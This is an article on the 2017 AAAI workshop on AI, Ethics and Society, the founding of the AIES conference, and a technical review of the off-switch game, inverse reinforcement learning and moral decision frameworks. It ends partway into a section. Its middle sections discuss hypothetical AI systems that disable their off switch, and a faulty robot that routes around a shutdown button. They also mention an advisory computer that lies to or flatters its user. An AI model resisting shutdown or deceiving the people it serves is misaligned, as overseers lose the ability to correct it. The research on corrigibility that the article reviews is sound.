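# The AAAI-17 Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society (San Francisco, February 2017)

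## The workshop, its programme and the conference that followed

The third International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society took place in San Francisco on Saturday 4 February 2017. It was one of 17 workshops at the thirty-first research conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs one of the field's main yearly meetings. The workshop's web page, AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017), gives its focus as "the ethical and societal implications of building AI systems". Researchers presented ten papers, Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California gave an invited talk, and four of the authors closed the meeting with a panel. A year later AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, started a full conference on the same subject, the AAAI/ACM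 Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

Some terms recur in nearly all the papers. AI ethics is a loose name for the whole area. AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) divided it into work on keeping AI research and its uses under adequate human oversight, and work on building systems that behave as users and society would want. Machine ethics, which is part of the second kind of work, aims to build moral rules or moral judgement into a machine's decisions, for instance by deciding when a care robot should tell a nurse that a patient has refused medicine.

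Value alignment has a similar aim but grew out of AI safety research. It means making an AI system pursue what people value rather than a faulty statement of it. Ten months after the workshop, Perry (2017) wrote in *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop* that the discussion had so far been mainly among technical researchers and had focused on techniques for teaching values to machines.

The best known of those techniques is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a system observes how someone behaves and infers the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing. A reward function is a rule that gives a learning system a score for each action in each state. The system learns whatever behaviour brings the highest total, so a badly written rule produces bad behaviour. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up can raise its score by tipping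 the dust out and collecting it again. In the workshop paper *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticised the turn to IRL as a guarantee of ethical AI. They argued that a machine must also explicitly represent norms, which are social or moral rules about what one must, may or must not do in given circumstances.

### Austin, Phoenix, San Francisco

The series began in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, with a workshop titled "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics". Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales who would chair the next two workshops, edited its papers as an AAAI technical report, according to the computer science bibliography dblp (*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop*, 2015). One of the speakers recalled in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*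 that nearly all the talks came back to the philosopher Philippa Foot's runaway train, which will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and sends it towards one. Researchers at Austin added a computer that advises the person at the lever. They asked whether it may lie about who is on the other track, whether it may flatter the person into doing what it calculates to be right, and when people stop checking its judgement and simply accept it.

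Other Austin papers dealt with design. Michael Anderson and Susan Anderson proposed having a machine learn from the decisions of a board of ethicists and using an "ethical Turing test" to compare its choices with theirs. The Liverpool group added an ethical layer on top of a robot's ordinary decision-making to filter out unacceptable options. The group used model checking, which mathematically proves properties of programs, to show that the filter worked as the programmer intended. Some in the audience doubted that a separate layer could cope with more complex situations. Many preferred a single utility function, which scores how good each choice is so that the machine can take the one with the highest score.

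The University of Liverpool account also describes a difficulty with that preference. A machine that maximises utility may learn, during training, to avoid situations in which a human trainer would make it choose an option it scores lower. The paper "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, addressed this problem. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. All but Armstrong worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studied how to keep very capable AI systems safe.

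MIRI had a larger part in the second workshop, in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. Jessica Taylor presented the "quantilizer", a system that picks at random from among its better options instead of always taking the top-scoring one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a poster that formalised the idea that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources. Fallenstein was scheduled to speak in the afternoon on aligning superintelligence with human interests. All three items appear in *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), the programme posted beforehand by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016), the morning held seven talks and six posters, and the afternoon went to a dozen or so short talks by researchers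 whose AI safety grants came from the institute, out of a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. The technical report therefore leaves out much of the workshop, since dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016) lists only eleven papers and none of the afternoon's talks.

The San Francisco workshop had no grant session and no paper from MIRI. The titles show a shift away from very capable machines. Besides the MIRI work, the 2016 workshop in Phoenix had included Walsh on why the technological singularity may never happen, Roman Yampolskiy on pathways to dangerous AI, Miles Brundage on modelling progress in AI, and a poster on playing games "across the superintelligence divide". In 2017 only a few papers dealt with such machines, and most dealt with the moral reasoning of systems that someone could already sketch or build. The suggested topics for 2016 had included "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity".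 The 2017 list omitted that phrase and added value alignment and the measurement of progress in AI.

The MIRI authors were absent, but *The Off-Switch Game*, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took up their question about correction and examined when a machine has reason to let a person turn it off. At least eight of the ten San Francisco papers had an author who had contributed to an earlier workshop. The Andersons had contributed to the first, in Austin, and Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell, Matthias Scheutz, Yampolskiy, Walsh, Judy Goldsmith and Emanuelle Burton to the second, in Phoenix.

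### The day's programme

Walsh chaired the organising committee, whose other five members were Paula Boddington and Brundage of Oxford, Joanna Bryson of Bath, Goldsmith of Kentucky and Benjamin Kuipers of Michigan. Their web page named eight topics. Four were largely technical: how to measure progress in AI, what safeguards AI research needs, how to align autonomous systems with human values, and which architectures would keep a machine's behaviour ethical. The other four were AI's effects on society, its effects on jobs, the use of autonomous agents by armed forces, and their use by businesses and others.

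The ten papers cover this list unevenly. About half are on ethical architectures or value alignment, and none is mainly about jobs, the military or commerce.

The table follows the order of the AAAI schedule, and the full titles come from the contents page of AAAI's technical report, *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

| Authors | Paper | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Judy Goldsmith, Emanuelle Burton | Why Teaching Ethics to AI Practitioners Is Important | 9.15–10.30 |
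| Sander Beckers | AAAI: An Argument Against Artificial Intelligence | 9.15–10.30 |
| Alexandra Coman, Benjamin Johnson, Gordon Briggs, David Aha | Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion: A Framework | 9.15–10.30 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell | The Off-Switch Game | 12.00–12.50 |
| Toby Walsh | The Meta-Turing Test | 12.00–12.50 |
| Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson, Vincent Berenz | A Value Driven Agent: Instantiation of a Case-Supported Principle-Based Behavior Paradigm | 14.15–15.30 |
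| Andrea Loreggia, Francesca Rossi, K. Brent Venable | Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly | 14.15–15.30 |
| Shabnam Ozlati, Roman Yampolskiy | The Formalization of AI Risk Management and Safety Standards | 14.15–15.30 |
| Vincent Conitzer, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg, Yuan Deng, Max Kramer | Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence | 16.00–16.50 |
| Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg, Matthias Scheutz | Value Alignment or Misalignment: What Will Keep Systems Accountable? | 16.00–16.50 |

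Each paper had about 25 minutes, which is generous for a workshop. The schedule shortens the title of the off-switch paper to "The Off Switch" and does not list its first author, Hadfield-Menell, as a speaker.

Tambe, who co-directed his university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, spoke in the hour before noon on "How Can AI be Used for Social Good? Key Techniques, Applications, and Results". His talk was the only part of the ethics workshop devoted to what AI might do for people rather than what it might do wrong. That weekend he also gave a talk of the same name at a neighbouring workshop on AI and operations research for social good, and spoke at a third workshop, on cyber security, about ten years of applying game theory to national security. There he stressed that users adopt a system only if its designers have understood the users' constraints.

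The hour-long panel, "Value Alignment: what and how?", began at 16.50. Walsh chaired it, and the speakers were Conitzer, Russell and Scheutz. Russell and Scheutz were likely to disagree, because Russell had helped to found inverse reinforcement learning and Scheutz's paper against relying on it had come up in the previous session. Conitzer, a computer scientist whose work drew on economics, was studying moral decisions with a philosopher and a neuroscientist. He and Russell had both spoken on learning human values a month earlier, at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute (2017) organised at Asilomar, California.

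No attendee seems to have published an account of what the panellists said in San Francisco, and the organisers did not write one. Anderson, Barták and colleagues (2017) collected workshop summaries for AAAI's *AI Magazine* in *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that this workshop's organiser had sent no report and reprinted the summary from the technical report instead.

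That summary mentions extra invited sessions on two related events, the White House initiative "Preparing for the Future of AI" and a New York University meeting on the ethics of AI. Both were current subjects at the time. AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2017), for example, introduces an issue in which SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on AI, reports that it had answered the White House's public request for information in 2016. But the posted schedule has no such sessions and no free slot for them. Most likely, the organisers wrote the summary while they were still planning the day, and the magazine later changed it to the past tense.

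Nobody published an attendance count for this workshop. Anderson and colleagues give a figure of 25 to 65 participants, which is the range for all the AAAI workshops that year. They also call 4 and 5 February a Sunday and Monday, but the 4th was a Saturday, as listed in dblp's *The Workshops of the The Thirty-First AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

The closest source to an organiser's view from that weekend is *What's Hot in AI & Ethics* (Goldsmith, 2017), a set of slides dated the day after the workshop. Its topics range from robot rights and Nick Bostrom's paperclip scenario, in which a machine does great harm by single-mindedly pursuing a trivial goal, to a pledge by technologists never to help the US government build databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin. The slides survey the field rather than report on the meeting, so the ten papers are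 the evidence for the workshop's content. They survive in full as WS-17-02, which Walsh edited and AAAI Press published, according to researchr's *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2017 AAAI Workshop* (2017).

### How AIES began

Later in 2017, SIGAI announced a new conference to be held alongside AAAI's meeting in New Orleans the following February. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* explained that AI was becoming more pervasive and that experts from many disciplines were needed to address worries about value alignment, data bias, regulation and lost jobs. The organisers asked for papers of up to six pages by 31 October 2017. To accommodate scholars outside computer science, where some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings, they let authors publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper instead.

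The conference had four programme areas. Rossi, then at IBM and the University of Padova, chaired the area on AI itself; the economist Jason Furman of Harvard chaired AI and jobs; Gary Marchant of Arizona State University chaired AI and law; and the philosopher Huw Price of Cambridge chaired AI and philosophy. AI had four sessions of papers, and law and philosophy had two each. Jobs had an invited talk by the economist Richard Freeman but no paper session. The programme guide, AAAI/ACM (2018), lists six sponsors: the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind Ethics & Society, the Future of Life Institute, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University.

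The conference was much bigger than the workshop. Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei of IBM, in a retrospective listed in AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018), reported a sold-out registration of over 300. Rossi, in an interview with ACM (2019), reported more than 250 participants and 61 presentations. Because of the conference's size, speakers had only ten minutes each, including questions, and then sat together on a 20-minute panel.

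The workshop papers had appeared in AAAI's series of technical reports, but the conference proceedings were to appear in the ACM Digital Library, according to the SIGAI announcement. The call for papers on the conference site, AAAI/ACM, listed both the AAAI and the ACM libraries. The researchr entry *Proceedings of the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018) shows that ACM published the volume, with the four programme chairs as editors.

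The overlap in names gives some support to the idea that the workshop simply grew into the conference. Four of the six San Francisco organisers (Boddington, Goldsmith, Kuipers and Walsh) sat on the first AIES programme committee, as did Conitzer, Russell, Venable and Tambe, making eight of its 44 members. Rossi chaired the AI area and served with Conitzer on the five-person steering committee. Value alignment was the subject of the 2017 panel and of the first paper session in New Orleans.

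The people best placed to confirm the link between the workshop and AIES did not mention it. The SIGAI announcement presents AIES as a new venture by two societies. Kuipers had helped to organise the workshop, but his retrospective with Mattei never refers to it and instead compares AIES with his first big AI conference, in 1973. The AI Matters editors wrote only that SIGAI "helped to start" the new event. Rossi told ACM that AIES met a need because no scientific conference had allowed AI researchers, philosophers, economists and other social scientists to present their work to one another. In a 2024 interview with ACM ByteCast, she traced her interest in AI ethics to a sabbatical year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, where she was the only computer scientist among about 50 fellows.

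Boddington, Bryson, Rossi and Walsh all spoke at a workshop at another large AI conference, held in New York in July 2016, whose programme is the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. AIES did not absorb all of the smaller gatherings at once, as Rossi, Venable and Walsh organised a symposium on AI and society for AAAI in spring 2018. The overlap in names is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because a small circle of researchers was attending every event on the subject. The San Francisco workshop was one of the places where the future organisers of AIES worked together. It may have led directly to the conference, but no statement from an organiser saying so has been found.

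AIES now meets separately from the AAAI conference. Burton, who had spoken in San Francisco on teaching ethics, was a programme co-chair of the eighth edition in Madrid in October 2025, according to AAAI/ACM's *AIES 2025 Program* (2025). The ninth met in Malmö, Sweden, on 12–14 October 2026, and AAAI's own press now publishes the proceedings (AAAI, 2026).

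## Switching off a machine and learning values from behaviour

The Berkeley and Tufts papers were both about machines that have to find out what people value. The Berkeley group treated a person's choices as evidence about a utility that the machine does not know, while the Tufts group argued that the machine also needs explicit norms.

### The off-switch game

A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In "Corrigibility", a paper from the Austin workshop, Soares and others had looked for a utility function that removes this reason, and at best found one that leaves the machine indifferent to being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design in which the machine gains by keeping the switch. The theorems below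 follow the version of 16 June 2017, four months after the workshop, so the talk in San Francisco may have differed in detail.

The game has one human, one robot and one action the robot might take, worth some amount U to the human. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0). The robot's payoff is always the human's utility. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

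Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so waiting yields 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 1.8 more than acting, even though acting already had a positive expected value.

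Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this by showing that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is because free information never makes a sensible decision-maker worse off on average. The result depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning cut the power at random, the robot would learn nothing about U and gain nothing by exposing itself to that risk.

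### When the human makes mistakes

If the human in the example picks the wrong option with probability e, waiting yields 2.8 − 4.6e, because the human stops some good actions and lets some bad ones through. Waiting beats acting only while e is below about 0.39. A robot that is certain about U has a reason to bypass the human if there is any chance of a mistake. For example, if it knows that the action is worth +4, acting yields 4 and waiting yields 4(1 − e).

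Theorem 2 puts uncertainty and error into one formula. It assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In the paper's main case the human errs mostly when little is at stake, so that the probability π of letting the action go ahead rises along an S-shaped curve as U rises. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two moves, is

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

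The product σ²·E[π′] is the benefit of waiting for the human's decision. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, σ², and with E[π′], the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as the action gets better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues loosely interpret E[π′] as a measure of the human's rationality. The drawback of waiting is the product |μ|·Pr(C), where Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess and |μ| is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it for no reason. If the human flips a coin, π′ is zero and Pr(C) is one half, so the robot loses half of |μ| by waiting. This matches the numerical example, where at e = 0.5 waiting yields 0.5 and acting yields 1.0.

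In the paper's example of when a robot should not wait, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain what it ought to do, and the toddler could neither recognise a driving fault nor respond sensibly to one. These facts make Δ negative, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

A robot can be too uncertain about what its customer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot that receives a noisy signal of the customer's preferences, and let the designer tell the robot that the signal is noisier than it really is. This gives the robot a stronger incentive to wait, but the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty is exactly what the evidence warrants. The loss from overstating the noise is steeper when the robot has to choose which of four or eight actions to propose, because a robot that disregards what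 it knows about the customer will often propose a poor one.

### What the critics changed

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the simplifying assumptions of a normal distribution and an S-shaped curve. They showed that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good and if bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. Their main theorem contains a slip. Its formula for waiting counts the bad actions that the human stops as losses, while the proof correctly counts those that the human lets through. A corollary repeats the slip and, taken literally, implies that acting is never better than waiting.

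In the proof's version, the two kinds of mistake have very different effects. In the example above, if the human errs only by stopping good actions, waiting becomes worse than acting once the error rate passes about 64%. If the human errs only by approving bad actions, waiting is never worse than acting, because even someone who approves everything leaves the robot with 1.0, the same as acting alone. A robot may therefore still ask a person whose oversight is worthless.

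Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper for the first AIES, raises a deeper objection because it concerns programming errors. It uses the Berkeley group's general model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot maximises a human's reward while still learning what that reward is. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with even odds, and a safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, the robot's code has a sign error that makes it score the −50 as +54. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the human wants, so no order, even one to shut down, can change its choice. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's average reward by 2.5, which is more than the rest of the game can add.

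Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown order. This restored a positive result, 0.9 on average, until he added a route around the state in which the button works, which the faulty robot took. Rewarding the robot for shutting down did not help, since a large enough reward also makes a robot without the fault shut down. Carey concluded that designers need a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that still works when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot must have no incentive to remove or avoid this module.

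The theorems still hold under their assumption that the robot's beliefs about the human are correctly specified. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where that assumption fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

They also assumed that the human knows at least as much as the robot about whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption, with Russell among the co-authors. In their main example an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

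| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So waiting for the human's approval is not always best, even when the human is perfectly rational and has the same interests as the assistant. Giving the human more information does not reliably make the assistant ask more often. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant asked less often once the human could see the full version number. Always asking is sure to be optimal only if the human already knows everything relevant that the assistant knows.

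In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied where the robot's uncertainty comes from. Their robot learns the human's utility from comparisons, such as which of two risottos the human prefers. They proved that, when the human makes errors, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that stored a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the human, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. If communicating lowers utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, because it would learn nothing from the answer.

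Benavoli and colleagues also criticised Wängberg's group for representing a mistaken human as someone who minimises utility. With only two options, minimising utility is the same as choosing wrongly, so the five-number result still holds. Their stronger criticism is that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences.

The switch also has to be the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this warning and conjectures that most agents will in practice treat their goals as settled, in which case the off-switch argument does not apply to them. It does not prove this conjecture, and it acknowledges rival views. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025)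 also requires the robot to be uncertain, but adds two more requirements, which are preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities in which some goods outweigh any amount of others.

### The Tufts case against learning from behaviour alone

Arnold and colleagues criticised an earlier suggestion by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that a system might acquire human values through IRL. They did not criticise or cite the off-switch result.

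They argued that people judge one another by more than behaviour, and named four things that a machine among people would have to account for. Their running example is someone opening a fire hydrant. We ask what the person intended, since that affects which consequences we hold them responsible for. We ask for their reasons, which may be as narrow as getting water or as broad as saving a house. We ask which norms applied, and these can conflict, as when a drought has led to limits on water use. We also ask about counterfactuals, meaning what else the person could have done and what they would have done in other circumstances. A reward function inferred from behaviour does not directly provide any of this information. For instance, two people may follow the same norm through different actions, one by calling a nurse for a patient in pain and the other by holding the patient's hand.

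The paper supports this with two small worked examples. In one, a shop sells a trinket for $30 to an agent who values it at $60. Buying it yields 30, while stealing it yields 60 minus a penalty of 100 if the shop catches the thief. If p is the chance of being caught, theft yields 60 − 100p on average, which is more than buying whenever p is under 0.3. The paper gives the amounts but not this threshold, which ignores a small charge for time spent in the shop. A system that applies IRL to such agents will learn to shoplift.

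This is weak evidence against IRL in particular, because a system that inferred explicit norms from the same thieves would presumably also conclude that taking things is permitted. Arnold and colleagues conceded that the problem affects moral learning by observation in general, and added only that IRL's opacity makes the fault harder to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to the system. They argued more persuasively that norms exist partly so that nobody has to try the forbidden act, and that a learner that only watches cannot choose which situations it sees.

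The other example concerns memory. It has three states, here called A, M and B, with M between the other two. One norm requires an agent that has been in A to pass through M to B. Another requires an agent that has been in B to pass through M and not return to B, so it must go to A. The correct path is A, M, B, M, A, M, B and so on, and the right action in M depends on where the agent has just been.

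Standard IRL looks for a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For any such reward, some policy that always takes the same action in M does at least as well as every other policy. But such a policy breaks the norms. Arnold and colleagues put its failure rate at 50%, but that is the rate for an agent that picks at random in M. An agent that always turns the same way moves back and forth between M and one neighbour, and it breaks a norm on every visit to M except possibly the first.

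From this they concluded that no reward function on these states captures the norm-abiding behaviour. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the correct alternation. But no reward on these states can make the alternation the only optimal policy. If alternating is optimal, both actions in M must be optimal, so always taking the same one is optimal too. Such a reward gives a machine no reason to follow the norms, so the practical objection stands.

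The obvious fix is to add the agent's last position to the state description. Arnold and colleagues argued that something other than IRL would have to decide which parts of the past to add. Recording the whole past would not work, because no state would ever recur and the system could not generalise.

### Explicit norms combined with learning

Their own proposal was a hybrid in which the designer writes norms as logical formulas, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can using only the actions that best satisfy them. In one example, a three-by-three grid has two goal squares. A formula forbids the nearer one, and the agent learns the route to the other. Norms that involve sequence need temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The system could also translate spoken instructions into formulas, or infer formulas from what people do.

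A year later Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a less abstract task. A robot should care for a patient if, and only if, the patient's most recent signal gave consent. The patient signals only occasionally, and the state does not record the last signal. Across 500 trials, IRL robots that had watched correct demonstrations chose wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, roughly what guessing would achieve.

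The comparison is incomplete because the researchers did not run their own method, norm inference, on the consent task. They said it could find the right formula in principle but would take a long time. They ran it instead on a four-by-four grid where the demonstrator pursued random rewards and followed no norm, and it often collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. IRL was also not given the one fact it needed for the consent task. Kasenberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that a designer who knows which facts about the past a norm will depend on practically knows the norm already and has no need to learn it.

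Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) built a different hybrid in *HAVA*, which cites the 2018 paper. Their system has fixed rules for safety and law, and it learns social norms from data. If the agent picks an action that the rules forbid, the system substitutes the nearest permitted one. It also keeps a "reputation" score between 0 and 1, which drops when the agent departs from the rules or the social norms and recovers slowly with good behaviour. A low score reduces the agent's rewards and increases its penalties. The designers supply the reward for the task, so the system does not learn its goal from data.

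Varys and colleagues tested it on a simulated car crossing a busy junction. Simulated human drivers took 217 to 225 time steps to cross. With the fixed rules alone, the car took about 150, accelerating aggressively but legally. With the learned norms alone, it took about 160 and didn't give way. With both, it took about 225, and a statistical test found no significant difference from the human drivers. This match is partly by design, because they tried several recovery speeds for the reputation score until one produced human-like driving. The learned part can be a neural network, which is hard to interpret, so it would not meet the Tufts demand that a machine give its reasons.

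### What each paper leaves open in the other

The off-switch game represents everything at stake in an action as a single number, its value to one person, and ignores anyone else's claims. If that person is a shoplifter, a robot that plays correctly will tell them it plans to steal the trinket, wait for approval and then steal it. The norms in the Tufts proposal would forbid the theft.

The Tufts paper calls for a machine that people can correct while it is acting, but does not examine whether the machine would have a reason to let them. An explicit norm is not enough to ensure that people can correct it. Carey's hard-coded button amounts to such a norm ("if told to shut down, shut down"), and his faulty robot did not break it, because it stayed away from the place where anyone could give the order. A designer could add another norm against avoiding the button, but would have to foresee every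 way of avoiding it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) connects the two papers' concerns, although it deals with goals rather than norms. In its example, a human and a robot are building one of two block shapes together, and the human wants the first. The only sensible next move for the first shape is to place a block at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top are equally good. If the robot gives the first shape probability b, seeing the human place a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b) under ordinary IRL, which is still below one half if b started below one third. A robot that is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it whatever the human does.

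This happens because ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts as if alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac had the robot assume instead that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. In the class of games they studied, the robot can then identify the goal from a single move, and the human can redirect the robot no matter how sure it was about the goal at the start.

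## Three methods for giving machines moral judgement

The Tufts group wanted machines to have explicit norms, but that leaves open where the norms come from and how a machine should weigh one moral consideration against another. Three other San Francisco papers addressed these questions. A group at Duke University suggested extending game theory or training a system on people's moral judgements. Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Vincent Berenz ranked a robot's actions by a principle derived from cases on which ethicists agree. Andrea Loreggia, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable adapted a notation AI researchers had developed for ordinary preferences, such as which wine to drink with meat.

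### The trust game and the runaway train

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) looked for a general method, so that designers would not have to invent moral rules for every new application. The paper also appeared in the proceedings of the main AAAI-17 conference, in the "blue sky" track.

Their first approach starts from a game tree, which sets out the players' possible moves in order and what each player gains or loses at each end point. Solving the tree gives a recommended move for each player. In the trust game, player 1 has $100 and may give any part of it to player 2. The experimenter triples what she gives, and player 2 may return any part of the tripled amount. If she gives $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she finishes with $125 and he with $75.

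If both players care only about their own money, no money changes hands. Player 2 moves last and loses every dollar he returns, so he would keep all $150. Player 1 foresees that giving $50 would leave her with only $50, so she keeps her $100. In experiments, however, people generally give money in both roles.

Conitzer and colleagues argued that player 2 owes player 1 something because she trusted him, and that the obvious fix, making him altruistic by counting some of her money in his payoff, leaves this out. If he had won the same $150 in a lottery, keeping it would not be a betrayal. A payoff based only on how the game ends would be the same in both cases, so the analysis has to take account of how the players got there.

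Conitzer had worked on such an analysis with Joshua Letchford and Kamal Jain in 2008. Their procedure solves the game selfishly, changes the players' preferences based on the result, and solves it again. After the change, player 2 wants player 1 to get at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless that would leave him with less than he had in that solution. In the selfish solution of the trust game, she gets $100 and he gets nothing. He now wants her to finish with at least $100, so he must return at least the $50 she gave.

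That makes trusting him safe, but she gains nothing if he returns exactly $50. She does gain in the simplified version that Conitzer and colleagues drew as a tree, where player 1 gives multiples of $50 and player 2 returns multiples of $100. If she gives $50, he has to return $100 to make up her loss, and she finishes with $150. By the same rule, if she gives her whole $100, he wants her to finish with at least $150, so he returns $200 of the $300 he receives. Both are then better off than in the selfish solution.

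The 2008 procedure covers only two-player games in which both players can see everything that has happened. Another limit, harder to overcome, is that game trees leave out some moral differences. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless player 1 diverts it to another track, where it will kill someone else. In their slides for the paper, Sinnott-Armstrong, Schaich Borg and colleagues assigned −100 to the victim and 0 to everyone else in either case, so the two branches differ only in who dies. Many people think it wrong to divert the train, but no method of solving the game can distinguish doing harm from allowing it, because the labels "do nothing" and "move train" are formally not part of the game.

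Conitzer and colleagues proposed marking one action at each decision point as "passive", so that a solution method could treat harm done by any other action as worse. But the slides also use the same game tree for a choice between saving one's own patient and saving someone else's. Neither choice is passive, so this case needs another label for roles. A further label may be needed for what people deserve, for instance if one of them had a criminal conviction before the game began. Each label builds in a moral judgement that somebody has already made, and with enough labels the general method starts to resemble the collection of special rules it was meant to replace.

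### Learning from labelled dilemmas

The Duke group's second approach is machine learning. Researchers describe each dilemma as a list of morally relevant features, ask people which actions are right, and train a classifier on the answers. For a car about to crash, the features might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a donated kidney, they might include how urgently the patient needs it and how likely their body is to reject it. For a new dilemma, the classifier outputs a verdict of right or wrong, a degree of wrongness, or a probability that the action is wrong.

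Choosing the features is difficult. Conitzer and colleagues asked whether it matters that one possible kidney recipient has made a large donation to medical research. To cover many domains, they looked to psychology, where Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph had proposed five foundations of moral judgement: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The slides include an example of the kind of test item that could supply labels, in which a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk, and respondents rate her action from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong".

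People will rate such items differently. The system could adopt the values of one person or group, use only the values everyone shares, or build a model of each person and let the models vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018) developed this last idea into an approach that learns a model of society's preferences and draws on voting theory.

Conitzer and colleagues considered the objection that a system trained on human judgements can at best be as moral as humans. They replied that pooling people's judgements may cancel out individual mistakes, making the system better than any one person, and that a learning algorithm may override some of the labels it was trained on. The system might also identify moral principles that nobody had noticed, which people could then use to improve their own intuitions.

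The reply about pooling is right for mistakes that people make independently. If each of five people judges correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is correct about 84% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a prejudice that most of the voters share. According to the paper, the wording of dilemmas and the order in which people see them can shift answers consistently, which is a reason to expect shared errors. The paper adds that a system meant to predict human judgement should reproduce these effects, while one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. Pooling helps more with predicting human judgement than with judging coherently.

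### A principle drawn from agreed cases

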